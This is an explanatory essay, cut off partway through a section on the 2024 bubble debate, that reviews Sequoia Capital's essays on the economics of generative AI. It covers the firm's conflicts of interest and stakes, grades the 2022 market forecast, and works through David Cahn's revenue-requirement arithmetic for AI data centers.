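# Sequoia Capital's essays on the economics of generative AI

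## Who writes the essays and what Sequoia stands to gain

Sequoia Capital is a venture capital firm in Menlo Park, California. It uses its clients' money to buy stakes in young companies and profits when a few of them become very valuable. Since September 2022, its partners have published essays on the economics of generative AI, which produces content such as text, images and computer code. About once a year, Sonya Huang and Pat Grady survey the market and forecast which kinds of company will do well. David Cahn compares what the industry spends on data centers with what customers pay for AI. In *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026), Cahn recounts that his estimate of the revenue needed to justify one year of that spending rose from $200 billion in September 2023 to $1.5 trillion in July 2026.

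The writers are professional investors, and Sequoia owns stakes in many of the companies they write about. That is a reason to read the essays carefully, though the firm's interests are not always what a reader might assume.

### How a venture firm earns its money, and why it publishes essays

Sequoia is 54 years old, and its investments include Apple, Google, YouTube, WhatsApp and Instagram, according to The Decoder's *Sequoia Capital bets on generative AI* (2022). The firm raises a fund from clients such as university endowments and charitable foundations, buys shares in private companies, and pays the clients back when a company lists on a stock exchange or a larger company buys it. Venture firms usually charge a yearly fee and keep part of the profit, commonly a fifth.

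Most startups return little, so a fund's result depends on one or two of them. Spark Capital put $75 million into the AI developer Anthropic in 2023, and by October 2026 its stake was worth $7 billion, more than 90 times as much, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *造富盛宴临近兑现* (2026). A firm that turned Anthropic down in 2023 gave up far more than it would have lost on several failed startups.

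Venture firms therefore compete to meet good founders early, and the founders of a promising company can choose whose money to take. The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders* gives an example. Sequoia passed on the chip startup Etched in 2023, when its founders were still students at Harvard. When Etched later raised more money, Grady, Huang and Sequoia's former leader Doug Leone flew with one of the founders, and another group of partners visited Etched's headquarters to look at its chip designs.

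An essay is a much cheaper way to get a founder's attention. Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI*, which opened the series, ends with a "Call for Startups", the email addresses of Huang and Grady, and an advertisement for Arc, the firm's program for very young companies. (Sequoia has since decided to shut Arc, as Dina reported in *‘We simply don’t see the need’* (2026).) In *AI’s $200B Question*, Cahn wrote of startups with paying customers, "We want to invest in these companies." He closed both that essay and its 2024 successor, Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $600B Question*, by asking people building in the field to write to him.

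Sequoia's clients are probably a second audience for the essays. An endowment about to give Sequoia money for AI investments will want some evidence that the firm has thought about AI. Sequoia raised $10 billion for its growth and expansion funds in the summer of 2026, according to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体's *红杉资本据悉完成一轮100亿美元募资，决定向Anthropic追加投资25亿美元*. Dina (2026) called it the biggest bet in the firm's history in *Sequoia Capital is putting $10bn behind AI and ‘reindustrialization’*.

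### The authors and the main essays

Huang is a partner at Sequoia and co-hosts its AI podcast, *Training Data*. Grady and Alfred Lin have run the firm since November 2025, when the previous leader, Roelof Botha, lost the post. Within a year, they halved the number of general partners, as the Swedish journalist Colliander wrote in *Sequoia halverar antalet partners* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*. They also dismantled the Sequoia Capital Fund, which Botha had set up so that the firm could hold its best companies long after they went public.

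Cahn came to Sequoia from Coatue, another technology investor, where he was a general partner and chief operating officer of the venture business. 20VC's *Sequoia's David Cahn on AI's $600BN Question* (2024) lists the AI companies Hugging Face and Runway among his investments there. Konstantine Buhler, a fourth partner, makes the broadest historical claims in the series, comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution.

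Huang and Grady credited OpenAI models as co-authors on three of the essays: GPT-3 in 2022, GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in 2024. In a postscript to the 2022 essay, they wrote that GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, had supplied "entire sentences and paragraphs of text" and helped with writer's block. The credits are partly a joke and partly a demonstration of the kind of product the essays recommend.

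These are the main essays:

- September 2022: *Generative AI: A Creative New World*, by Huang and Grady with GPT-3
- September 2023: *Generative AI's Act Two*, by Huang and Grady with GPT-4
- September 2023: *AI’s $200B Question*, by Cahn
- June 2024: *AI’s $600B Question*, by Cahn
- October 2024: *Generative AI's Act o1*, by Huang and Grady with o1
- 2025: *The $10 Trillion AI Revolution*, a video by Buhler
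- January 2026: *2026: This is AGI*, by Grady and Huang
- July 2026: *AI’s $1.5T Question*, by Cahn

Sequoia's website groups six of Cahn's pieces under the label "Perspective" as the series *AI's $600B Question*. Four of them are shorter follow-ups on data center construction and the rivalry between the big spenders. Cahn published the July 2026 update on his own Substack newsletter instead.

### The terms the essays use

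Suppose a startup sells contract-drafting software to law firms and took in $3 million last quarter. Its run-rate revenue, which is the latest quarter's revenue times four, is $12 million. This projection can overstate future revenue if customers leave. For every dollar of sales, the startup pays 40 cents to the developer of the AI model its software runs on. If it has no other direct costs, its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, is 60%.

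The startup belongs to the application layer, the companies that sell products built on somebody else's model. It pays a developer, perhaps OpenAI or Anthropic, that makes a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others build on. The developer often rents computers from a hyperscaler, one of the largest data center operators, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google. The hyperscaler bought most of its GPUs, the chips that most AI models run on, from Nvidia. Chips and data centers are the bottom layer. The hyperscaler's spending on chips, buildings and power equipment is capital expenditure, or capex, which is money paid up front for things that last several years.

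Money passes down through these layers from the law firm to Nvidia, but not all at the same time. The hyperscaler pays for the chips now and hopes that law firms will spend money later, and Cahn's calculation is about the gap between the hyperscaler's spending and the revenue it hopes for.

At the middle layer, Anthropic's run-rate revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026. In the third quarter the company made $1.72 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing power, up from 68 cents a year earlier, as Dina reported in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (2026). That ratio is related to gross margin but differs from it, because a model developer also uses computing power to train its next model.

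### What Sequoia owns

Sequoia has investments in every area the essays discuss, but for years it had little in foundation models. Entrepreneur India's *2025 to Test AI Ideas for Viability* (2024) named OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and Safe Superintelligence among Sequoia's holdings and put its total investment in foundation models at about $150 million, a modest sum for a firm of its size.

Sequoia then invested in Anthropic. In January 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Sequoia was about to make its first investment in the company, and The Decoder covered that report in *New Sequoia leadership greenlights first Anthropic investment amid $25 billion raise*. On February 12 Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) listed Sequoia among the investors in the completed round. On May 28 Anthropic (2026) named Sequoia as one of four lead investors in a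 further $65 billion round at a $965 billion valuation.

Anthropic did not say how much Sequoia invested, and the figures in the press come from unnamed people. 钛媒体 reported that Sequoia's partners considered adding $1 billion in May and settled on $2.5 billion. By October the total had reached $3 billion for a stake of about 1%, according to 金融界. Sequoia declined to comment.

These figures are inconsistent. If Sequoia invested $2.5 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and the other $500 million at $380 billion, it bought about 0.4% of Anthropic. Even at the lower valuation, $3 billion would have bought only 0.8%. Either the stake is smaller than reported, or Sequoia invested more, or it got some of its shares on better terms.

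Anthropic (2026) completed its stock market listing on November 20, and at the end of its first week of trading it was worth $1.6 trillion. Sequoia's stake was then worth $16 billion if it held 1% of the company, or a little over $6 billion if it held 0.4%. Either way, Sequoia had at least doubled its money on paper within the year. 钛媒体's *Anthropic获老股东加码，红杉资本、光速创投等拟向其IPO再投数十亿美元* named Sequoia among the existing owners who planned to buy more shares in the listing.

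Sequoia also broke with custom by holding OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic at once. Venture firms have traditionally picked one company in a market and avoided its competitors, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI backer Sequoia Capital in talks to join Anthropic’s proposed $25B megaround* (2026). Sequoia had been strict about this. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sequoia Capital is Reportedly Joining Anthropic’s Latest Funding Round* recalls that in 2020 the firm walked away from the payments startup Finix because it overlapped with Stripe, which Sequoia already partly owned. Botha had been wary of concentrating money in a few AI companies, but Lin and Grady approved the Anthropic purchase. Grady also co-writes the yearly market essay, and *2026: This is AGI* appeared in the same month as the first reports of the deal.

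The essays and Sequoia's holdings overlap even more closely at the application layer. In *Generative AI's Act o1*, Huang and Grady's examples of the next kind of software include Harvey (for lawyers), Glean (search within a company's documents), Sierra (customer service), Factory (programming) and XBOW (security testing). Sequoia has invested in all five. *2026: This is AGI* uses the recruiting tool Juicebox as an example, and Cahn led Sequoia's investment in Juicebox, according to 20VC's *Sequoia Partner, David Cahn* (2025).

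Examples from an investor's own portfolio are weak evidence that a type of company does well, because the investor gains if readers think so. Sequoia may still have chosen them in good faith, since investors know their own companies best and presumably bought the shares because they believed the argument. The 2022 essay includes a general disclosure, "We have already made a number of investments in this landscape", but does not say which of the companies it names are among them.

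### Which way the interest points

In September 2023, Cahn warned that companies were building too many data centers, and in June 2024 he wrote that the AI bubble was "reaching a tipping point". Such warnings are unexpected from a venture firm, but they conflict with Sequoia's interests less than they seem to, because a glut of data centers would mostly help the companies it backs. Readers therefore have less reason to trust them as statements against interest.

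The mechanism is in the essays themselves. Many AI startups, Cahn noted in 2023, were spending a large part of their venture capital on GPUs. In other words Sequoia's money was passing through the startups to the owners of data centers and on to Nvidia. If data center owners build too much, they have to cut prices to fill their machines, and the same investment then keeps a startup going for longer. In the contract-drafting example, a fall in the model bill from 40 cents to 20 cents per dollar of sales would lift the startup's gross margin from 60% to 80%. (It would not keep all of this for long, as its competitors' costs fall too and customers will ask for lower prices.)

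Cahn wrote in *AI’s $600B Question* that falling GPU prices are good for startups, and that if he was right, the damage would fall "primarily" on investors. He did not specify which investors, but his reasons were price wars among companies that rent out GPUs and how quickly old chips lose value, so he seems to have meant data center owners. Sequoia mostly owns shares in companies that rent computing power from them.

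Sequoia Capital also gives founders the same practical advice in its warnings as in its optimistic essays, telling them to stop worrying about infrastructure and build products for customers. In an essay on what it calls the "Cognitive Revolution", it similarly predicts that the future Rockefellers and Carnegies of AI will be "the startups being built right now". This claim deserves the most suspicion because a firm that invests in startups would like founders and clients to believe it whether or not it is true.

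Still, the warnings could have cost Sequoia money. OpenAI and xAI needed outside investors to pay for their computing, and an investor whom Cahn convinced in 2024 would have offered less for their shares. He also mocked the belief that AGI, AI with general human-level ability, was "coming tomorrow" and that everyone had to stockpile GPUs, though some model developers were making a similar case to investors. Sequoia published his essays on its own website. The risk was small, since Sequoia had perhaps $150 million at stake in model developers, but a firm that cared only about the price of its holdings would not have taken it.

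By July 2026 the risk was larger. Sequoia had about $3 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic's May funding round included $15 billion that hyperscalers had already committed, so a collapse in their spending could hurt the company's funding even as it made computing cheaper. Cahn nevertheless published his highest figure yet. In the same post he singled out Anthropic's growth, writing that "we should all stand in awe" of it, but did not mention that Sequoia had helped lead the May round.

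## The 2022 market forecast and Sequoia's own review of it

Huang and Grady published the first essay on Sequoia Capital's website in September 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At the time, few people outside the technology industry had used a language model. *AI Arrives* (2022), in the newsletter Workweek, covered the essay the week it came out and described the models as "still mostly toys", though extremely powerful ones. A year later, Huang and Grady reviewed their forecast in Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI’s Act Two* and listed five errors and five successes.

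### The argument of the 2022 essay

Older AI mostly analyzed things. It flagged fraud, for example, or predicted when a parcel would arrive. Generative AI makes new things, and Huang and Grady told its history in four waves:

1. Before 2015, small models were good at analysis but could not write or code at a human level.
2. From 2015, researchers built ever larger models. A design from Google called the transformer made them quicker to train, and the computing power used in training grew about a millionfold in five years.
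3. From 2022, models became cheaper to run, and developers who had been stuck on waiting lists got access to them.
4. "Now", "killer apps" would emerge, meaning products so useful that people adopt the technology to get them.

The third and fourth waves begin in the same year, so the fourth was a forecast. Huang and Grady called the existing applications "somewhat gimmicky and thin". They based the forecast on a comparison with smartphones, whose cameras and GPS made new kinds of app possible. The comparison is a reason to expect new products, but we can't infer from it who will own them. Independent companies made many of the best iPhone apps because Apple didn't want to enter businesses such as taxi services. A company that owns a general-purpose model can enter its customers' markets much more easily than Apple could.

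Sequoia Capital expected an application to be a user interface plus a "little brain" sitting on the "big brain" of a foundation model. For the contract-drafting startup, the little brain would be a version of the general model that the startup had fine-tuned, or trained further, on its customers' contracts. That would make the product better at contracts and perhaps cheaper to run. Sequoia expected many such companies to start by offering plugins for existing software and later try to replace that software.

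Huang and Grady argued that a data flywheel would stop competitors from copying the startup. As lawyers use the product, their corrections show which drafts were good. The startup trains its model on those corrections, the drafts improve, and more lawyers sign up. A competitor that starts later has fewer corrections to learn from and never catches up.

The flywheel works only if the startup's data improves its product by more than a competitor can gain by switching to a newer foundation model. In a hypothetical case, lawyers accept 60% of the startup's drafts unchanged, and a year of corrections raises this to 70%. If a new general model then reaches 80% without special training, the startup loses its lead. Something like this happened to the copywriting companies Jasper and Copy.ai, two of the essay's examples, when ChatGPT began writing marketing copy for free.

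### From "10% more efficient" to "trillions of dollars"

Huang and Grady estimated the size of the market in three sentences. They reasoned that billions of people do knowledge or creative work, that AI can make them at least 10% more efficient or creative, and that it could therefore generate trillions of dollars of economic value. They gave no wage figure and no source for the 10%.

If there are 1 billion such workers, fewer than the essay's "billions", and they earn an average of $20,000 a year, their wages total $20 trillion. A 10% gain is then worth $2 trillion a year, or about 2% of what the world economy produced in 2022. If AI helps with only half of the work, the gain is still $1 trillion. So the arithmetic is plausible, provided people use the time they save for something worth paying for.

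Paul Roetzer, who runs the Marketing AI Institute, called the estimate conservative and thought a three- to fivefold gain in productivity was plausible, according to the institute's *Sequoia Capital Goes All-In on Generative AI*. On the same assumptions, tripling output would add $40 trillion a year, roughly 40% of world output in 2022. Customers would have to buy three times as many legal briefs and advertisements at today's prices, which seems unlikely.

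The larger flaw in the argument is that AI companies collect only part of the value AI creates. In the example, each worker's employer gains $2,000 a year. If half of the workers subscribe at $20 a month, AI companies collect $120 billion a year, which is 6% of the $2 trillion. Employers, their customers and workers keep the rest.

Huang and Grady skipped this step. They hoped AI would push the cost of producing one more piece of creative or knowledge work toward zero, creating economic value "and commensurate market cap". But if a draft contract costs almost nothing to produce and several companies can produce it, competition will push its price down too, and most of the benefit will go to people who need contracts. AI companies could then be worth a small fraction of the value AI creates. By September 2023, Huang and Grady counted more than $1 billion in revenue at generative AI startups,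 which was a fast start for a new kind of software but only about one two-thousandth of the $2 trillion.

Venture investors still make this kind of estimate. Appenzeller and Li (2025), in *The Trillion Dollar AI Software Development Stack*, written for Sequoia's competitor Andreessen Horowitz, started from about 30 million software developers worldwide and noted that estimates run from 27 million to 47 million. If each developer produces $100,000 of value a year (also an assumption), their work is worth $2.7 trillion to $4.7 trillion in total. AI companies would receive only part of that.

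### The forecast chart

The 2022 essay also contained a chart of what models would be able to do in later years, with the warning that everything from 2025 on was "just a guess". The Decoder, which reproduced the chart, took it to mean that by 2030 AI would largely replace or comprehensively complement human work in code, language and images. In paraphrase, the entries for 2025 and 2030 were:

| Type of model | 2025 | 2030 |
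|---|---|---|
| Text | Final drafts better than the average person's | Final drafts better than a professional writer's |
| Code | A draft product from a written description | A final product from a written description, better than full-time developers' work |
| Images | Final drafts in fields such as product design and architecture | Final drafts better than those of professional artists, designers and photographers |
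| Video, 3D and games | Second drafts | An "AI Roblox", with games and films as personalized dreams |

For text, models had almost certainly met the 2025 forecast by then, because the average person rarely writes anything for publication. The scholarly review *Advances in artificial intelligence* describes AI tools as widely used for articles, blog posts, essays and reports. The 2030 forecast is harder to judge, because people pay professional writers partly for their research and for a name that readers trust, and a comparison of drafts would not measure those things.

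The code forecast for 2025 also came true. *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025) reported that Replit and Lovable, which build working software from a written description, had reached millions of consumers by December 2025. The 2030 forecast is well on its way to coming true. At a 2026 conference run by AI Engineer, a speaker named Browne retracted his earlier prediction that models would stop improving. He said that Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, could have handled most of the tickets from his previous job. Tickets are tasks that someone has already defined, so his remark doesn't cover the part of a developer's job that involves working out what to build. By December 2026, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. For well-defined work, the 2030 forecast now looks too cautious.

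For images, the 2025 forecast was half right. A model can produce a finished advertisement or product picture, and Google's Nano Banana made 200 million images in its first week, by the company's count. But an architect's final draft includes dimensions and structural details that a picture lacks. On the 2030 forecast, a Midjourney image had won a prize at a Colorado art show before the essay appeared, but one local prize is weak evidence about professionals in general. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025), an experiment comparing professional artists with laypeople, found that expertise still helped people who worked with AI.

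Video models developed faster than Huang and Grady expected, and Sequoia later changed the text. The English original is preserved in a Chinese reprint, Huang and Grady's *AI创作,一门万亿美元的大生意?* (2022), dated September 28. In it, they describe video and 3D models as "further behind" and expect the first general ones in one to two years. Meta presented a video model, Make-A-Video, the day after the reprint. The version now on Sequoia Capital's website describes these models as "coming up the curve quickly" and says research organizations are releasing them "as we speak", which makes the forecast more accurate than the original.

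By 2025 video had at least reached the second-draft stage. Google's Veo 3 generated picture and sound together, which Moore and Moore considered arguably the breakthrough for AI video. The "AI Roblox" of 2030 does not exist yet, and the closest thing to it is being built by Roblox itself, the online platform where users make games for one another. Its users can already create interactive objects such as cars from a written prompt, but generating fully playable worlds from text or an image was still a laboratory project when GamesRadar+'s *Roblox brags about its experimental AI tech* appeared. In June 2026 Roblox hired the founders of Morpheus AI to help build photorealistic worlds for many players at once (Roblox, 2026). Huang and Grady put such games in 2030 in their chart, but in the text they list them among things to dream of "multiple decades out".

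### How Huang and Grady graded themselves

The first error they admitted in 2023 was expecting progress to be too slow. They said they had thought "intern-level code generation", Hollywood-quality video and natural-sounding speech were nearly a decade away. Only the video claim matches their 2022 forecast. In the chart, AI would draft whole software products by 2025 and outperform full-time developers by 2030, and the essay gave no date for natural speech. They were also generous in what they counted as evidence that the future had arrived, including a film festival held by Runway, whose model then made silent clips a few seconds long. The correction makes the original forecast look more timid than it was and progress look faster, which suits an investor in AI.

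The other four admissions are more useful.

The 2022 essay described computing as getting cheaper but did not discuss whether there would be enough of it. By 2023, many startups had customers but could not get the GPUs to serve them. That shortage later eased, but supply limits appeared elsewhere. In Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026*, Cahn noted that TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, had increased its revenue by 50% since 2022 but its capital spending by only 10%. He also expected shortages of generators and cooling equipment.

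**Model makers and application companies did not separate cleanly.** The most successful early products came from companies that made both the model and the application, which contradicted the "little brain" picture. Huang and Grady still expected them to separate. In January 2026 they wrote in Sequoia Capital's *2026* that designing agent software belonged to the application layer, but one of their three examples was Claude Code, a product of the model maker Anthropic.

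Sequoia recalled that in 2022 most of the market was still empty apart from a few crowded areas such as copywriting. A year later, it said, many areas had "more competition than opportunity", and Google and Adobe had responded faster than expected. This has held up, though competition does not always spread customers evenly. For most of 2025, fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another major model provider, according to Moore and Moore. Google was still catching up, as Gemini's desktop users grew 155% in a year while ChatGPT's grew 23%.

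Huang and Grady conceded that startups' data moats, the protection their data gave them against competitors, were weak because new foundation models might wipe them out. They now put more faith in products that fit customers' routines and connect users with one another. This was the most important correction, because the flywheel had been their main reason for expecting applications to stay profitable. Google's recovery supports the correction. Gemini had well under half of ChatGPT's users in 2025, yet Google's Nano Banana model brought in 10 million new users in a week. A better model attracted users, as the flywheel predicts, but Google hadn't needed the most users to build it.

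The successes Sequoia listed are less clear-cut. The first, "Generative AI is a thing", was true but hard to get wrong. The third was that developers would find uses nobody had imagined. Sequoia's evidence was the range of startups that had pitched to it, which shows what founders hoped to sell rather than what anybody bought. The fifth was that copyright, ethics and "existential dread" had become hot topics. In 2022 Huang and Grady had written only that copyright, trust and safety, and costs were "far from resolved", and had not mentioned existential dread.

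Sequoia was more justified in claiming the fourth success, its prediction that products would develop beyond autocomplete and first drafts. The 2022 essay predicted that users would increasingly refine a result instead of accepting it or starting over, and by 2023 Midjourney let them extend an image or redo part of it.

The second success, the arrival of killer apps, is the strongest. ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in six weeks, while Instagram took two and a half years. But ChatGPT is also the best evidence for one of the errors, because it belongs to the company that makes the model, and Huang and Grady had expected a different kind of company to own the killer app. They didn't grade the claim about trillions of dollars.

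### Whether users came back

*Act Two* is more critical of the market than of Huang and Grady's own 2022 forecast. They called the first year's products novelties that started from the technology, and said the next ones had to start from a customer's problem. They cited Cahn's $200 billion question about what all the new data centers were for, and showed that people tried AI apps but didn't keep using them.

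One measure was retention, the share of new users still using an app after a month. Schwartz's *Generative AI Apps Struggle With Retention and Engagement* gives the figures from their charts. The median AI app kept 42% of its users, compared with 63% for the median established consumer app. ChatGPT kept 56%, and the game Candy Crush kept 48%.

The other was DAU/MAU, the number of people who use a product on an average day divided by the number who use it at least once in the month. The median AI app had a ratio of 14%, which means that its average user opened it on about four days out of 30. The best consumer companies had 60% to 65%, and WhatsApp had 85%.

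A low ratio of daily to monthly users doesn't always mean a product is poor. People use tax software a few days a year and gladly pay for it, and a tool that someone opens every working day but never on weekends can't get much above 70%. Rapid growth also lowers the ratio, because a person who signs up on the 25th counts as a monthly user but has only a few days left that month to use the product. Huang and Grady's retention chart covered phone apps, and ChatGPT's phone app was only a few months old, with much of ChatGPT's use still in web browsers. The ratio also doesn't measure how much money a company makes. Midjourney reportedly earned hundreds of millions of dollars with a team of eleven. The AI companion app Character had the highest ratio of the AI apps, 41%, and its founders left for Google in 2024.

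Later figures are much better for ChatGPT and mixed for the other products. Moore and Moore, who also work for Andreessen Horowitz, took the ratios for ChatGPT and Gemini from the data firm Yipit. The ratios for xAI's Grok and Meta AI can be calculated from the daily and monthly user numbers that Moore and Moore give.

| Product | Date | DAU/MAU | Days of use in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 2023 | 85% | about 26 |
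| Median established consumer app | 2023 | 51% | 15 |
| ChatGPT | 2023 | 14% | 4 |
| ChatGPT | 2025 | 36% | 11 |
| Grok | 2025 | 25% | 7 or 8 |
| Gemini | 2025 | 21% | 6 |
| Meta AI | 2025 | 16% | 5 |

The figures for the two years come from different data and perhaps different devices, so the rise from 14% to 36% is only approximate. It is too large to be all noise, and it happened while ChatGPT was growing to between 800 million and 900 million weekly users. (OpenAI gave a figure of 1.2 billion in September 2026, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*.) ChatGPT was still well short of the 2023 median of 51% for established apps.

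Retention improved too. ChatGPT kept 50% of its desktop users after twelve months, nearly the share its phone app had kept after one month in 2023. Gemini kept 25%. The gap was smaller among paying customers, of whom ChatGPT kept 68% and Gemini 57%, presumably because people who pay have already decided that they need the product. OpenAI's video app Sora was well known and had more than 12 million downloads, but it kept fewer than 8% of its users after 30 days.

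## How much revenue AI must earn to repay its data centers

Since 2023, Cahn has been estimating how much end customers must pay, over the life of the equipment, to justify one year's spending on AI data centers. He derives this revenue requirement from a single public number, Nvidia's sales.

### The formula

In September 2023, analysts expected Nvidia to be selling GPUs at a rate of at least $50 billion a year by December. Cahn assumed that running a GPU in a data center costs about as much as buying it, which brings the total cost to $100 billion. The companies that use the GPUs, such as software startups, also have to make money. Cahn assumed a margin of 50%, meaning that they keep half of their revenue after costs, so their customers have to pay them $200 billion to cover the $100 billion cost.

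Revenue requirement = Nvidia's yearly data center sales × 2 × 2

Cahn has updated the figure three times:

| Date | Nvidia's yearly sales | After the first doubling | Revenue requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| June 2024 | about $150 billion | $300 billion | $600 billion |
| June 2025 | $210 billion | $420 billion | $840 billion |
| July 2026 | about $375 billion | $750 billion | $1.5 trillion |

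The $210 billion comes from Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*. The Nvidia figures for 2024 and 2026 are Cahn's totals divided by four.

The July 2026 figure is already out of date. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data center products in the three months to October 25, 2026, about 93% of its revenue of $115.8 billion. That is $430 billion a year, which gives a requirement of $1.7 trillion under Cahn's formula, though he did not calculate this figure himself. Cahn prefers to use the sales expected in Nvidia's last quarter of the year, for which the company forecasts total revenue of about $130 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That quarter has an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Adjusting for the extra week and assuming the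 same data center share raises the requirement to $1.8 trillion.

Cahn also checked his July figure against capex forecasts. Most put hyperscalers' data center capex in 2026 at around $750 billion, and doubling that to account for the margin again gives $1.5 trillion. Newer capex figures are close to $750 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion. *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a FactSet estimate near $800 billion, which includes finance leases and customer prepayments.

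The match is partly luck. The four hyperscalers spent $210 billion on capex last quarter. If half of that had gone to Nvidia's chips, Nvidia would have sold them about $105 billion of chips, but it sold them $60 billion. Hyperscalers also buy expensive memory and chips of their own design, and about a third of Amazon's capex went to businesses other than its cloud. Nvidia sold another $47.5 billion to smaller clouds and other companies, whose spending is missing from the hyperscaler total. The two differences roughly cancel out. Cahn expects the Nvidia method's figures to become increasingly too low because of memory prices and rival chips.

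### What the two doublings stand for

Both multipliers have stayed at two, but Cahn has changed what they cover.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | Energy to run the GPUs | Energy, buildings, backup generators and so on | Data center capex other than chips |
| Second doubling | A 50% margin for the GPU's end user and nothing for the cloud owner | A 50% gross margin for the end user | A 50% margin for the hyperscaler and the AI product company together |

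In Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question*, Cahn explained that he had used "energy" as shorthand for all non-GPU costs, and that Nvidia gave the same 50% share in a presentation to analysts. But electricity is a running cost, not capex, so in the 2026 version the margin has to cover it. The margin also has to cover the hyperscaler's profit, which Cahn left out in 2023 while warning that it would raise the total.

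To earn 10% a year on their $750 billion over five years, the hyperscalers would have to collect about $198 billion a year, or $989 billion in all, before paying for electricity. If the companies that rent the machines also keep half of their revenue, end customers must pay nearly $2 trillion. A 50% margin may be too generous. Anthropic took in $1.72 per dollar of computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that ratio would make the total $1.7 trillion. At that ratio Anthropic roughly broke even, with an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. So $1.5 trillion is, if anything, a low estimate of the revenue that would satisfy every company in the chain.

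### From lifetime revenue to yearly revenue

In 2023, Cahn compared his $200 billion figure with a deliberately generous guess at what AI was earning. He assumed $10 billion each for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple, and $5 billion each for Oracle, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, X and Tesla. Adding OpenAI's $1 billion brings the total to $71 billion, and he called the shortfall a "$125B+ hole". In June 2024, he kept the same guesses, added a few more companies, and calculated a hole of $500 billion. A year later, he wrote that his guesses for the big technology companies had probably been too high.

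This subtraction is flawed because the $71 billion is revenue per year, while the $200 billion is revenue over the whole life of the equipment. At $71 billion a year, GPUs that last five years would bring in $355 billion, so there would be no hole.

The subtraction works only if companies buy the same amount of equipment every year. After five years, they would be running five years' worth of purchases, and each year's purchases would need to earn a fifth of their $200 billion annually, so the industry would need $200 billion a year. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *AI industry needs to earn $600 billion per year* likewise holds only if the industry had been spending at the mid-2024 rate for as long as its machines last. In 2024 the industry had only just reached that rate, so it needed much less.

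A fairer yearly figure adds up the purchases still in use and divides by their life. Cahn's four estimates sum to $3.14 trillion, which he rounds to $3 trillion. He notes that a precise total would use sales over the preceding twelve months instead of run rates (this would make it smaller, because sales were growing). The answer depends heavily on how long chips last and whether they are running yet:

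| Equipment that has to earn its cost | Assumed life | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| All four years' purchases | 5 years | about $630 billion |
| The last three years' purchases, with the oldest worn out | 3 years | about $980 billion |
| The first three years' purchases, with the newest not yet running | 5 years | about $330 billion |

### What customers pay now

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which is $68 billion annualized. Its run-rate revenue was $81 billion on October 31. Ehsan explains that Anthropic calculates this figure by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding twelve months of subscription fees, so a single good month can raise it quickly.

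The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported that OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the same quarter. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November. In September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had put its recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. That is hard to reconcile with a $10 billion quarter, so the $50 billion figure is probably more reliable.

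Together the two companies have run-rate revenue of about $131 billion. Adding the hyperscalers' sales is harder because much of the same money passes through them. Suppose a law firm pays the contract-drafting startup $100, the startup pays Anthropic $40, and Anthropic pays Amazon about $23 for computing. The three companies report a total of about $163 in revenue, but only the law firm's $100 counts toward Cahn's requirement. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, and all three resell its models, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

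Hyperscalers' cloud figures also include ordinary storage and databases. Amazon's cloud took in $46 billion in the third quarter, up 39% (Bishop, 2026, *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years*). Microsoft's Azure took in $33.2 billion, up 48% (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Together, the two clouds added about $95 billion in annualized revenue over the year. Counting all of that increase as AI revenue, including what OpenAI and Anthropic paid, would bring the total to about $226 billion. But that total leaves out Google's cloud, Chinese companies, the startups' own markup, and any extra advertising that AI helps Google and Meta sell.

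The total is probably in the low hundreds of billions of dollars, well short of $630 billion a year but perhaps not far from the $330 billion that the older equipment has to earn.

Revenue is also growing faster than capex. OpenAI's quarterly revenue almost tripled in a year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), while Anthropic's rose twelvefold from $1.4 billion. Their combined revenue grew more than fivefold, while the four big spenders' capex grew by 84%. Another year of growth at the same rate would take the two companies' revenue past $700 billion.

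OpenAI's annualized revenue didn't grow between September and November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. Anthropic warned investors that its growth would slow, possibly sharply. Meanwhile, the revenue needed to repay the data centers will keep rising. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion of capex is likely in 2027. That would add $2 trillion to Cahn's total and raise the revenue needed each year to about $1 trillion, assuming the assets last five years.

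### The 2024 bubble debate

The main objection to Cahn's first essay was that GPUs are like railroad tracks, and that the trains and towns eventually come after the tracks are built. Cahn partly agreed but gave three reasons why investors could still lose money.

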